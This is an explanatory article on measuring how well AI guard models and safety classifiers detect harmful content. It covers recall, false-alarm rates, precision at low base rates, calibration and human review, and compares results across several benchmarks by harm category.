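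The formula works poorly for small samples and for recall near 0% or 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against it for tests with fewer than a few hundred items and recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also adopts the Wilson interval for yes-or-no results. For 40 catches out of 50, the Wilson interval is 67% to 89%, slightly lower than the simple formula's 69% to 91%. The difference is clearer when recall is near 0% or 100%. In *SalamahBench*, the guard model PolyGuard had a recall of 5% on 60 unsafe replies about self-harm, with a published interval of 1.7% to 13.7%. The simple formula would have given a lower limit below zero.

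Testing many categories also produces large gaps by chance. Suppose a detector has a true recall of 80% in each of 14 categories, with 100 harmful items per category. Sampling error alone would typically put the highest and lowest measured recall about 14 points apart. Iris had a gap of 27 points, with 87 to 157 harmful requests per category, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it, though it could explain the order of categories with similar scores.

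### A common false-alarm rate

Recall is only comparable between categories if their false-alarm rates are about the same, since a detector can raise its recall by flagging more items. Suppose it catches 90% of violent items and flags 20% of their harmless counterparts, while for privacy the figures are 75% and 5%. Raising the threshold for violence until it also flags only 5% of harmless items might reduce recall to 80% or to 50%. We can't tell which from the original figures, so we can't tell whether the detector is better at separating harmful from harmless items for violence or for privacy.

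*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends averaging recall with the share of harmless items that pass. This gives 85% for both categories in the example, even though their errors are very different. The average is useful for choosing between models, but it doesn't replace the two separate rates.

Using the same threshold for every category shows what a system with that setting would catch. Using a separate threshold for each category, chosen to flag 5% of its harmless items, shows which kinds of harm are harder to tell apart from harmless text. Ovalle and colleagues used a single threshold that flagged at most 5% of all safe requests, so the share of safe requests flagged within one category could be higher or lower.

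Ideally, testers choose thresholds on one set of items and measure recall on another. Ovalle and colleagues used the same items for both, but when they checked the effect by repeatedly splitting the data, no model's recall changed by more than 1.2 points. Reusing items is riskier for small categories. With 40 harmless items, a 5% limit on false alarms allows only two, so a single odd item can move the threshold.

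Many prompted models give only a verdict. If the provider reveals the model's probabilities for "safe" and "unsafe", testers can calculate a score from them. Otherwise they can only report the recall and false-alarm rate of those verdicts. The report should also include settings such as reasoning effort. At the 5% limit, Qwen3.8-27B caught fewer harmful requests at its highest effort (66.1%) than at low effort (70.6%).

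### F1, precision and rare harm

Precision and F1 both depend on the share of harmful items in the test. If s is that share, R is recall and A is the false-alarm rate, then precision is sR / (sR + (1 − s)A). The table uses a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5% throughout.

| Share of items that are harmful | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 86% |
| 20% | 80% | 80% |
| 10% | 64% | 71% |
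| 2.7% | 31% | 44% |
| 1% | 14% | 24% |

The detector is equally good in every row. If half of a test's violence items but only a tenth of its privacy items are harmful, the detector will have an F1 of 86% on violence and 71% on privacy without being any worse at privacy. Changing the labelling rule can have a similar effect. When Harsh and colleagues raised the toxicity score at which a text counted as harmful, the harmful share fell from 90.6% to 24.5% and Qwen Guard's F1 fell from 82% to 49%, although its recall rose.

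The 2.7% row is realistic for a social platform. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) judged 2.7% of 1,000 random Bluesky posts to be unsafe. Out of 10,000 such posts, 270 would be harmful, and the detector would flag 216 of them. It would also flag about 487 of the 9,730 harmless posts, so fewer than a third of its flags would be correct. The 2.7% estimate is based on only 27 unsafe posts, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 1.9% to 3.9%, which would mean a precision of about 23% to 39%.

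Posts in any single category are rarer still. If threats made up a tenth of harmful posts, a threat detector with the same two rates would have a precision of about 4%. A false-alarm rate that looks low in a balanced test may therefore be far too high for reviewers who handle only threats.

Accuracy can make a classifier look better as positive cases become rarer. In an example in *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026), accuracy rises from 85% to 90% while F1 falls from 0.842 to 0.016.

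F1 also depends on which class counts as positive. *Performance metrics in machine learning* gives an example in which the same results produce an F1 of 0.727 when the rarer class is positive and 0.984 when the other class is. A table of F1 scores should therefore give the share of items that are harmful and state that "harmful" is the positive class. The public leaderboard of GuardBench, which combines 40 safety datasets, reports only F1 for large groups of prompts and replies. Readers can use it to rank guard models on the same items, but not to find out which kinds of harm the models miss.

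### Safety-Flag

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tests detectors on 198 to 200 items from each of seven datasets, about half of them harmful, with every label converted to "flag" or "do not flag". To check the conversion, two newer models labelled 150 items from six of the datasets. Their agreement with the converted labels (kappa) was 0.89 and 0.87 overall, but only 0.68 and 0.61 on the Aegis dataset.

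Hu tested six general-purpose models and four guard models, plus three reference models outside the main comparison. All are much less capable than the strongest models of late 2026. The figures below are averages across datasets. The guard models' averages leave out Ethics, a set of moral judgements that their policies don't cover.

| Model | Type | False-alarm rate | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|---|
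| Qwen2.5-32B | General-purpose | 18.6% | 8.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | General-purpose | 27.2% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | General-purpose | 15.1% | 26.1% |
| Mistral-7B | General-purpose | 40.3% | 10.2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | General-purpose | 9.8% | 54.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | General-purpose | 84.8% | 7.7% |
| WildGuard 7B | Guard | 13.1% | 10.9% |
| Aegis 7B | Guard | 18.7% | 16.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Guard | 4.8% | 34.5% |
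| ShieldGemma 9B | Guard | 3.8% | 50.2% |
| gpt-5.4-mini | Reference | 9.7% | 19.4% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | Reference | 5.7% | 24.9% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Reference | 16.5% | 20.8% |

Llama-3.1-8B missed few harmful items, but only because it flagged almost everything. A test without harmless items would have ranked it among the best. OLMo-2-7B flagged too little. For example, it missed "disabled children should not be allowed in public schools", which is openly exclusionary but contains no slur, while Gemma and Mistral flagged it. The two newest OpenAI models in the table had few false alarms, but one missed about a fifth of the harmful items and the other about a quarter. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to reason before answering, had far fewer false alarms than the original but missed more harmful items.

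The guard models' figures partly reflect their policies and training. ShieldGemma, whose policy covers only four types of harm, missed most of the harmful items in BeaverTails, which covers 14. WildGuard and Aegis were trained on data that overlaps with the datasets of the same names, which may have raised their figures.

Results also varied between datasets. The table gives false alarms and then misses, in percent.

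| Dataset | What the model judges | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Prompt and reply | 66 / 13 | 7 / 94 | 36 / 13 |
| XSTest | Prompt | 97 / 0 | 9 / 16 | 34 / 0 |
| Ethics | Described action | 100 / 0 | 3 / 79 | 25 / 6 |
| WildGuard | Prompt, sometimes disguised | 68 / 21 | 6 / 31 | 25 / 12 |
| Aegis | Prompt or exchange | 83 / 3 | 41 / 21 | 30 / 6 |
| ToxiChat | Dialogue | 86 / 16 | 2 / 66 | 7 / 13 |
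| ToxiGen | Statement about a group | 94 / 1 | 1 / 72 | 33 / 2 |

These rows are datasets rather than harm categories. Each has its own unit, source and definition of harm, so OLMo's 94% on BeaverTails and 16% on XSTest can't show which kinds of harm it detects poorly. Safety-Flag is better suited to comparing detectors on the same items.

Hu found that 50 items per dataset were enough to show whether each of the five ranked models leaned towards false alarms or misses. But that is about 350 items in total, and the models differ greatly. Each miss rate in the table is based on only about 100 harmful items, so small differences between the rates mean little.

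For some models, the exact prompt matters more than the sample size. Every item was a multiple-choice question in which (A) meant "flag" and (B) meant "do not flag". When Hu swapped the letters, OLMo's miss rate on Ethics fell from 80% to 2%, and its false-alarm rate rose from 3% to 73%. Llama's false-alarm rate on XSTest fell from 97% to 33%. Llama's 85% average therefore reflects one prompt, and a different prompt might have produced a much lower figure.

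### Calibration

A detector is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Hu measured this with *expected calibration error*, which is found by sorting answers into ten groups by confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps, with larger groups given more weight. All six general-purpose models were overconfident, with errors from about 13 points for OLMo and Qwen2.5-32B to 37 for Llama.

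Hu corrected this with *temperature scaling*, which divides the log-odds of "flag" by a number fitted on separate items. If Gemma gives "flag" a probability of 99%, the log-odds are about 4.6. Dividing by its fitted temperature of 6.2 gives 0.74, which corresponds to 68%. Scaling reduced calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, but it didn't correct any wrong verdicts because it never moves a probability across 50%.

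Low average calibration error doesn't make a detector safe to use. OLMo had one of the lowest average errors but missed more than half of the harmful items. Its error was 31 points on harmful items and 6 on harmless ones, while Llama's was 3 on harmful items and 73 on harmless ones. Testers comparing categories should check calibration separately for the harmful and harmless items in each category.

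The correction also depends on the share of harmful items. In a balanced test, a calibrated score of 68% means odds of about 2 to 1 that an item is harmful. If only 2.7% of posts are harmful and they otherwise resemble the test items, the same score means a probability of about 5.5% that a post is harmful.

### Sending uncertain items to people

A model's confidence is also useful for deciding which items people should review. Hu ranked each model's answers by confidence, removed the least confident 20% or 50%, and measured the model's error rate on the rest.

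| Model | No review | 20% reviewed | 50% reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 7.3% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 12.6% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.5% | 13.7% | 8.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 25.5% | 20.9% | 12.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 29.0% | 24.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.4% | 43.3% | 33.2% |

If reviewers were always right, checking the least confident 20% of items would remove about 57% of Qwen2.5-32B's errors but only 28% of OLMo's and 25% of Llama's. Checking a random 20% would remove 20% of each model's errors. Choosing items by confidence helps little with OLMo and Llama because they make many of their mistakes with high confidence. Temperature scaling doesn't help, since it doesn't change how the items rank by confidence.

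The models' stated confidence, on a scale from 1 to 10, was better calibrated than the probabilities behind their answers, but worse at ranking answers by how likely they were to be wrong. If the provider reveals the probabilities, a team should therefore use them to choose which items people review.

Hu also estimated which model's errors would do the least damage overall at different shares of harmful content, and found that OLMo was preferable when harm was rare. That conclusion needs to be checked against a baseline program that never flags anything. If 5% of items are harmful, OLMo makes about 12 errors per 100 items and the baseline makes 5, so the baseline is better if misses and false alarms are equally bad. Comparing the models this way is only useful if a miss is considerably worse than a false alarm, as it usually is for serious harm.

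### Checklist for a per-category table

- **Harmful items:** Look for the number in each category. With 100 per category and recall around 80%, a gap of less than about 11 points could be chance.
- **False alarms:** Check whether each category has its own rate, and whether the harmless items resemble the harmful ones.
- **Definitions:** Compare the policy with the one the detector was built for, and don't match categories across papers by name alone.
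- **Sources and wording:** Check whether one category has easier sources or more explicit items than another.
- **Counting rules:** Find out whether a flag under the wrong category counts as a catch, and what happens to refusals and "controversial" verdicts.
- **Settings:** Look for the threshold, the exact prompt and the reasoning effort.
- **F1 or precision:** Find the share of harmful items before comparing rows, and recalculate precision for the share expected in real traffic.

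## Detection rates across harm categories in text

Harsh and colleagues measured how well 14 openly available guard models detect eight kinds of harm, using 79,331 English items. On average, the models caught 78% of self-harm items and 71% of violence items, but only 43% of threats. The low rate for threats may not mean that they are harder to detect, because the threats and self-harm items come from different datasets with different kinds of labels, and other benchmarks rank the same categories differently.

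### Fourteen guard models and eight categories

The benchmark combines four public datasets. HarmBench contributes 103 harmful requests, StrongREJECT 154, and BeaverTails 11,553 human-labelled harmful items. The other 67,521 items are fragments of web text from RealToxicityPrompts, of which 31,583 count as harmful. The eight categories all fall under "safety" in a risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, so the benchmark leaves out privacy violations, financial crime and cybercrime.

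Three of the 14 models (EthicalEye, PoliteGuard and MetaHateBERT) are small classifiers of an older type. PoliteGuard judges only politeness, and MetaHateBERT only hate speech. The second column below gives the average recall without these three.

| Harm category | Mean of all 14 | Mean of the other 11 | Qwen Guard | Llama Guard 4 | EthicalEye |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 78% | 90% | 98% | 82% | 42% |
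| Violence | 71% | 85% | 98% | 81% | 19% |
| Hate speech | 62% | 66% | 89% | 33% | 48% |
| Sexual content | 59% | 63% | 89% | 30% | 78% |
| Health misinformation | 57% | 67% | 82% | 57% | 22% |
| Harassment | 54% | 50% | 78% | 19% | 90% |
| Profanity | 51% | 47% | 76% | 12% | 92% |
| Threats | 43% | 46% | 73% | 21% | 44% |

Without the small classifiers, average recall is between 46% and 50% for harassment, profanity and threats, so threats no longer stand out as the hardest category. Individual models also differ widely in which categories they detect well. EthicalEye catches 92% of profanity and 19% of violence, while Llama Guard 4 catches 12% of profanity and 81% of violence.

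Some of the published figures are inconsistent. GuardReasoner's recall on harassment is 29% in one table and 42% in another. The item counts for the eight categories add up to 78,380, although only 43,393 items are harmful. The counts probably include harmless items, so readers can't tell how many harmful items were used to calculate most of the recall figures. The self-harm figure is based on at most 173 harmful items.

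### False alarms and the "controversial" verdict

Harsh and colleagues rank the models by recall because they consider misses more dangerous than false alarms. They don't list false-alarm rates, but readers can calculate them from the other figures.

| Detector | Recall | Precision | False-alarm rate (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard, "controversial" counted as unsafe | 84% | 69% | 46% |
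| Nemotron Safety Guard | 77% | 75% | 31% |
| WildGuard | 74% | 73% | 33% |
| Granite Guardian | 69% | 77% | 25% |
| PoliteGuard | 59% | 57% | 54% |
| Qwen Guard, "controversial" counted as safe | 47% | 89% | 7% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 33% | 79% | 11% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 25% | 81% | 7% |

Qwen Guard ranks first if its "controversial" label counts as unsafe, but tenth if it counts as safe. The recall for each category in the first table counts the label as unsafe, a setting in which Qwen Guard also flags nearly half of the harmless items. PoliteGuard ranks above Llama Guard 4 even though it flags harmless items almost as often as harmful ones.

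Qwen Guard flags freely, but it also separates harmful from harmless items better than gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and Llama Guard 4. When its "controversial" label is counted as safe, it has about the same false-alarm rate as gpt-oss-safeguard-20b but catches almost twice as many harmful items. It also catches more harmful items than Llama Guard 4, with fewer false alarms.

All the harmless items come from RealToxicityPrompts, so a detector that flagged every mention of suicide could score very well on self-harm with few extra false alarms.

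### Threats from one dataset, self-harm from another

BeaverTails supplies all of the self-harm items and many of the violence items, while most of the threat and profanity items come from RealToxicityPrompts. Because recall varies enormously between datasets, a difference in recall between self-harm and threats may partly reflect the datasets they come from.

| Detector | HarmBench | StrongREJECT | BeaverTails | RealToxicityPrompts |
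|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard | 100% | 55% | 95% | 80% |
| WildGuard | 100% | 100% | 93% | 67% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 92% | 93% | 63% | 22% |
| EthicalEye | 7% | 23% | 31% | 71% |

Harsh and colleagues also compared the sources and concluded that models rank consistently across them. This is roughly true of the larger models, but EthicalEye ranks third on RealToxicityPrompts and next to last on BeaverTails. Even a consistent ranking of models wouldn't show that harm categories rank consistently, which would require recall for each category within each source. The paper doesn't report those figures.

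People labelled BeaverTails, while the classifier Perspective supplied the labels for RealToxicityPrompts. For each type of toxicity, Harsh and colleagues averaged Perspective's scores for a prompt and its continuation, and they called the item harmful if the highest average was above 0.5. A mild prompt that scores 0.2 would count as harmful if its continuation scored 0.9, because the average is 0.55. Harsh and colleagues report evaluating only prompts, so the detectors may never have seen the continuations that made some items count as harmful.

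Many of the items are also borderline. When Harsh and colleagues moved the cut-off, the number of items counted as harmful changed so much that about 79% of the harmless items must score between 0.3 and 0.5. Likewise, about 76% of the harmful items from RealToxicityPrompts score between 0.5 and 0.7. A detector with a slightly different threshold for toxicity from Perspective's will therefore be marked wrong on many items.

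Borderline labels can't explain all of the misses. Recall on RealToxicityPrompts items that score above 0.7, calculated from the results at different cut-offs, is about 89% for Qwen Guard and 77% for WildGuard, but only 29% for Llama Guard 4. Llama Guard's misses probably have more to do with its policy, because none of its 14 hazard categories covers profanity or ordinary insults.

Detection also seems to vary by kind of harm within a single source. The paper's description of its sources suggests that nearly all of the violence items come from BeaverTails, HarmBench and StrongREJECT. If so, Llama Guard 4 would catch about 80% of the violence in BeaverTails, but little more than a third of the items left after excluding violence, self-harm and health. Those remaining items are mostly hate and sexual content. By the same calculation, Qwen Guard would catch at least 98% of the violence and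 about 90% of the remaining items.

Other benchmarks also label different categories in different ways. Majumdar and colleagues drew 1,000 labelled Bluesky posts from nine categories. An automatic service had applied the self-harm and nudity labels, while human moderators had applied the threat and rudeness labels. If a detector did better on self-harm than on threats in this sample, the difference in labelling could be part of the reason.

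### A claim about explicit and implicit harm

Harsh and colleagues report that Llama Guard 4 misses 18.9% of harm in "explicit" categories and 83.0% in "implicit" ones. They suggest that it relies on matching keywords instead of understanding meaning. They don't say which categories belong to which group, but the explicit ones are probably violence and self-harm, because its miss rates there (19.3% and 18.5%) average 18.9%. The implicit ones are probably harassment (81.4%), profanity (87.9%) and threats (79.5%), which average 83.0% to within rounding.

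Profanity therefore appears to count as implicit harm, although it is the most explicit kind of wording. Moving it to the explicit group would raise that group's miss rate to about 42% and leave the implicit group's at about 80%, shrinking the gap from 64 points to 39. Also, a detector that relied on keywords shouldn't miss 88% of profanity.

EthicalEye's results show why labeling whole harm categories "explicit" or "implicit" is misleading. Under the same grouping, this small toxicity classifier misses about 70% of "explicit" harm and 25% of "implicit" harm. This is more likely because it recognizes rude language and does poorly on calmly worded requests for violent or self-destructive advice than because it is far better at detecting implied harm than plainly stated harm.

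A category such as threats includes both explicit and veiled items, so measuring how wording affects detection requires labeling how explicit each item is, or using pairs of items with the same meaning but different wording.

### The same detectors on another benchmark

BELLS-O, the benchmark by Waibl and colleagues, avoids some of these problems because most of its categories draw on the same mixture of sources. Six of its detectors also appear in the 14-model benchmark, which allows a comparison of the same models on different items. The table gives percent recall, first in the 14-model benchmark and then in BELLS-O. The first category appears in BELLS-O as "physical harm".

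| Detector | Violence | Self-harm | Hate speech | Sexual content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 97 / 95 | 96 / 82 | 81 / 83 | 73 / 98 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard | 96 / 97 | 93 / 89 | 71 / 83 | 83 / 99 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 90 / 98 | 93 / 81 | 76 / 83 | 77 / 99 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 81 / 87 | 82 / 64 | 33 / 42 | 30 / 80 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 37 / 96 | 61 / 87 | 34 / 71 | 27 / 81 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 70 / 52 | 96 / 36 | 65 / 3 | 64 / 4 |

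Sexual content looks much harder to detect than self-harm for the first four detectors in the 14-model benchmark, but easier in BELLS-O. Llama Guard 4's recall on sexual content differs by 50 points between the two benchmarks. Since the model is the same, the difference must come from the items, the labels or the way each team ran it. Results for ShieldGemma and gpt-oss-safeguard differ most between the benchmarks, in opposite directions. Both models classify content using a guideline or policy in the prompt, so a difference in those instructions probably explains much of the change.

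The next table shows the average recall of all the detectors in BELLS-O, 24 on prompts and 23 on replies.

| Harm category | Prompts | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating, plagiarism, fake credentials and spam | 66% | 72% |
| Hate speech | 73% | Not tested |
| Scams, manipulation and misinformation | 74% | 78% |
| Privacy | 76% | 89% |
| Self-harm | 78% | 86% |
| Hacking and malware | 86% | 90% |
| Sexual content | 87% | 86% |
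| Other illegal activities | 87% | 91% |
| Physical harm | 90% | 95% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | 91% | 93% |
| Harm to minors | 91% | 93% |

The detectors flagged an average of 1.4% of harmless prompts, so their high detection rates didn't come from flagging everything. However, the harmless prompts were all clearly innocent.

Some of the low averages reflect disagreement about policy. Many developers wouldn't treat help with a student's essay as a safety problem, and OpenAI's moderation service has no category for privacy. That service caught 46% of the privacy prompts and 38% of the scam and manipulation prompts, compared with 74% of all harmful prompts. These lower rates matter to a team that wants to block such requests, but they don't show that the underlying model failed to understand them.

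Waibl and colleagues define a *blind spot* as a category in which a detector's recall is at least 20 points below its own recall across all categories. They found 30, of which 19 were in the cheating or manipulation categories. None was in physical harm, weapons of mass destruction or harm to minors. Some of the others are more surprising:

- Llama Guard 4 caught 42% of hate speech, against 70% overall.
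- GPT-5.2, a prompted model, caught 64% of hate speech and 67% of self-harm, against 90% overall.
- Claude Haiku 4.5, also a prompted model, caught 38% of self-harm prompts, against 65% overall. On replies about self-harm, it caught 89%.

Each category has only 100 harmful prompts, so a gap just over 20 points could be partly due to chance. The prompted models' instruction was also very short and asked only whether the text was harmful. In separate runs, a longer instruction raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy from 74.5% to 84.5% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 93.9% to 86.1%. The categories in which prompted models often miss harmful text may therefore change with the instruction.

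In BELLS-O, counting "controversial" as safe instead of harmful lowers the recall of Qwen3Guard's 8-billion-parameter version by 13 points, to 82.3%. Harsh and colleagues found a much larger drop of 37 points for a 4-billion-parameter version. BELLS-O excludes borderline prompts, so Qwen3Guard presumably labeled a smaller share of prompts "controversial".

The model used to write test prompts can affect the results. In an early run, Ministral, a small Mistral model, caught about 97% of the harmful prompts. Waibl and colleagues noticed that another Mistral-based model had written the machine-generated ones. After they had those prompts paraphrased, Ministral's recall fell to 94%, while other detectors' scores barely changed. The paraphrasing changed only 380 of the 1,100 harmful prompts, so Ministral's recall on those must have fallen by roughly 9 points.

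### Iris Content Guard on requests and replies

Neither benchmark compares detectors at the same false-alarm rate. Ovalle and colleagues did so in November 2026, setting each detector's threshold to flag at most 5% of safe items. They built one of the detectors, Iris Content Guard, and ran the comparison on their own test, which follows the policy they trained Iris on.

In the table, "any" is the share of harmful items that Iris flagged under any category, and "own" is the share it flagged under the correct one. "Best other" is the highest recall among eight configurations of seven other models, including the general-purpose models DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. All figures are percentages.

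| Harm category | Requests: any | Requests: own | Requests: best other | Replies: any | Replies: own | Replies: best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coercive control and grooming | 88.3 | 82.5 | 70.8 | 89.5 | 88.4 | 54.7 |
| Fraud | 87.5 | 84.1 | 79.5 | 100.0 | 97.3 | 78.7 |
| Privacy | 86.6 | 86.6 | 81.2 | 95.4 | 95.4 | 64.6 |
| Sexual content | 86.5 | 74.0 | 81.2 | 98.1 | 94.2 | 96.2 |
| Hate and harassment | 85.0 | 83.2 | 78.8 | 94.9 | 94.9 | 81.4 |
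| Biological weapons | 81.5 | 81.5 | 62.3 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 53.6 |
| Violence and threats | 77.1 | 76.0 | 58.3 | 86.2 | 86.2 | 72.4 |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | 76.6 | 74.5 | 74.5 | 95.8 | 93.8 | 81.2 |
| Illegal activities | 76.4 | 66.4 | 78.2 | 90.0 | 85.0 | 67.5 |
| Hacking and malware | 76.3 | 75.3 | 80.6 | 97.3 | 97.3 | 77.3 |
| Self-harm | 75.3 | 74.2 | 68.8 | 93.2 | 93.2 | 51.4 |
| Sex crimes | 73.6 | 72.4 | 56.3 | 95.2 | 95.2 | 66.7 |
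| Child safety (non-sexual) | 73.3 | 68.9 | 58.9 | 94.9 | 88.6 | 43.0 |
| Chemical weapons | 61.1 | 59.2 | 65.6 | 91.7 | 90.0 | 80.0 |

Iris caught 78.6% of harmful requests and 93.2% of harmful replies. The difference is largest for chemical weapons, where recall rises from 61% for requests to 92% for replies. This may be because a question about a chemical can have an innocent purpose, while a reply with production steps shows what the information could do. Requests about chemical weapons are the hardest for Iris, yet prompts about weapons of mass destruction are among the easiest in BELLS-O. One reason may be that the test of Iris includes harmful requests from a grey area, whereas BELLS-O has only clear cases.

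The categories also rank differently here than in the other two benchmarks. Self-harm, violence, hate and sexual content appear in all three, although the hate category here includes harassment. Of these four, self-harm has the highest average recall in the 14-model benchmark, the third-highest in BELLS-O, and the lowest for Iris on requests. Sexual content is last in the 14-model benchmark and first for Iris. Violence is also hard for the other models in the comparison by Ovalle and colleagues, the best of which caught only 58% of violent requests.

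When a request is flagged under the wrong category, that category is usually a related kind of harm. Ovalle and colleagues attribute the large gaps between "any" and "own" for requests about sexual content and illegal activities to overlap with categories such as sex crimes and fraud. The training method also allows for overlap, because the developers gave each harmful example at most one negative label, always in an unrelated category. If the labelling models assigned a harmful example to illegal activities, for instance, Iris would not be trained to score it low for fraud.

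The overlap is much smaller on replies, where overall recall falls only from 93.2% to 91.5%. Child safety has the largest drop on replies, at 6.3 points.

The comparison with the other models needs more caution. All but Qwen3Guard received Iris's policy in their prompts, but only Iris had learned it in training. The other models' figures for replies also depend heavily on the 5% limit. Raising the limit to 10% increased the share of harmful replies caught from 48.3% to 87.0% for GLM-5.3-Flash and from 93.2% to 97.5% for Iris.

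Iris did not keep its lead on public benchmarks. Ovalle and colleagues removed items whose labels clashed with their policy and measured F1 at each model's default setting. Iris averaged 94.1% on requests, against 94.2% for GLM-5.3-Flash, and 93.3% on replies, against 93.9% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The researchers used GLM and DeepSeek to choose which items to remove, which may have raised those two models' scores. Without removals, the small guard model Shieldstral led on both requests and replies.

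These results suggest that the large gaps in the table depend partly on the developers' own test. The table is therefore probably more reliable for finding Iris's relative weaknesses than for predicting the size of its lead on another team's data. The results don't contradict Iris's lead at the 5% limit, since F1 at a default setting measures something else.

### Comparisons without category figures

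Many comparisons of guard models report scores only by dataset. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, by Artificial Analysis, covers 7,232 prompts from WildGuardTest, ToxicChat and XSTest, and its main score is the average F1 on the three datasets. Artificial Analysis produced it in partnership with NVIDIA, whose Nemotron guard models are among those tested, but says it conducted the analysis independently.

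An average F1 score is hard to interpret because F1 depends on the share of harmful prompts, which is about 7% in ToxicChat and 44% in XSTest. Artificial Analysis also charts recall and the share of safe prompts allowed. These measures avoid this problem, but they still don't separate threats from fraud or self-harm. For high-stakes uses, Artificial Analysis recommends giving more weight to recall on the relevant harms than to overall F1.

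### Specialised domains

General benchmarks mostly cover harms that any chatbot might encounter. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), also known as GuardSet-X, tested 19 detectors in eight domains, including finance, law, education and human resources. (The guard model PolyGuard is a different project.) The researchers extracted over 1,000 safety rules from more than 150 policy documents, such as platform rules and professional codes. They then used language models with weak safeguards to write items that broke each rule and harmless items on the same topics.

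The table gives F1 and then recall for four detectors, in percent. "GDPR" refers to rules based on the European Union's data-protection law.

| Domain | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 4 | WildGuard | Granite Guardian 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messaging and posting platforms | 50 / 36 | 62 / 55 | 76 / 85 | 71 / 82 |
| GDPR | 64 / 60 | 6 / 3 | 66 / 90 | 78 / 88 |
| Finance | 65 / 83 | 59 / 61 | 87 / 77 | 90 / 86 |
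| Law | 62 / 87 | 57 / 66 | 76 / 64 | 80 / 74 |
| Education | 45 / 31 | 34 / 23 | 69 / 65 | 80 / 84 |
| Code generation | 51 / 36 | 39 / 29 | 55 / 50 | 64 / 55 |
| Cybersecurity | 88 / 86 | 84 / 76 | 80 / 86 | 85 / 90 |

Recall alone would be misleading here, because a program that flagged every item would have a recall of 100%. Its F1 would be 67%, since about half of the items are harmful. Llama Guard 2 has a recall of 87% in law but an F1 of only 62%, which implies that it flagged around nine in ten harmless legal items and could hardly distinguish them from harmful ones. WildGuard has a recall of 90% on GDPR violations, but its implied false-alarm rate is around 80%. In law, WildGuard caught fewer harmful items but flagged only about 3% of harmless ones.

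Detectors in this test were more likely to miss harm than to raise false alarms. Across the social-media domain, average precision was 70% and average recall was 48%. Results varied widely between categories, even on one platform. Under Instagram's rules, the average F1 was 71.5% for hate speech but 27.3% for identity misrepresentation. Kang and colleagues suggest that developers have paid too little attention to some risks that real policies cover.

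Newer versions of a guard model can get better at detecting some kinds of harm and worse at detecting others. On the Instagram rules, average F1 rose from 29% for the first Llama Guard to 61% for Llama Guard 4, and F1 on misinformation rose from 5% to 69%. But F1 on hate speech fell from 78% for Llama Guard 3 to 73% for Llama Guard 4. On GDPR violations, recall fell from 60% for Llama Guard 2 to 3% for Llama Guard 4. A team that upgrades its detector should test each category again, even if the new version has a better average.

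Kang and colleagues found that most detectors did better on conversations in which the user's aim emerges gradually than on single statements or instructions. After they excluded five detectors that did very poorly, 12 of the remaining 14 had a higher F1 on conversations about code and 13 on conversations about cybersecurity, with an average gain of more than 5%. The conversations contain extra clues to the user's aim, so a detector that reads only the latest message may miss harm it would have caught by reading the whole exchange.

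## Detecting bias and offensive language

Biased and offensive language includes some of the easiest text to detect, such as slurs, swearing and open insults, and some of the hardest, such as stereotypes, irony, coded terms and calls for exclusion, which often contain no harsh words. For example, readers can recognize "Great, a woman is fixing the boiler, so bring a coat on Monday" as sexist only by inferring the belief that women are bad at repairs. Recall for the whole category therefore depends heavily on the mix of explicit and implicit items in the test.

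Harsh words can also mislead a detector, because people swear at friends, quote abuse to condemn it and reclaim slurs. Platform policies often consider the author's intent. However, *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content* (2025), a review of detection models and their training data, found that the models typically aren't designed to capture it.

Detecting a biased sentence is a different task from answering questions without bias. *ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan and colleagues, 2026) tested the second task by asking 11 models questions that did not give enough information to answer. Open-weight models showed over six times as much bias when a cue, such as praying five times a day, implied a person's group as when the text named the group.

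### Latent Hatred and ToxiGen

Latent Hatred, by ElSherief and colleagues, is one of two datasets researchers often use to test the harder cases. It contains tweets that accounts of US extremist groups posted between 2015 and 2017, according to *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (Cheremetiev, Ngo and colleagues, 2025). The harmless tweets come from the same accounts as the hateful ones and often discuss the same subjects. One harmless tweet calls white supremacy pure evil. Researchers can therefore use the dataset to measure both how often a detector misses hostile meaning in real posts and how often it flags harmless talk about race or religion. They can't use it to measure how well a detector handles ordinary users' posts or newer coded terms.

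ToxiGen is a dataset of toxic and benign statements about 13 minority groups, written by a language model, with some designed to get past existing classifiers. One hateful statement ties people's worth to the melanin in their skin, without using a slur or naming a race. People checked a subset, and Cheremetiev and colleagues used 9,900 of these items, 3,774 of them hateful. Because the same kinds of statement recur for each group, ToxiGen helps compare how well a detector protects different groups. But its machine-written statements are less varied than real posts.

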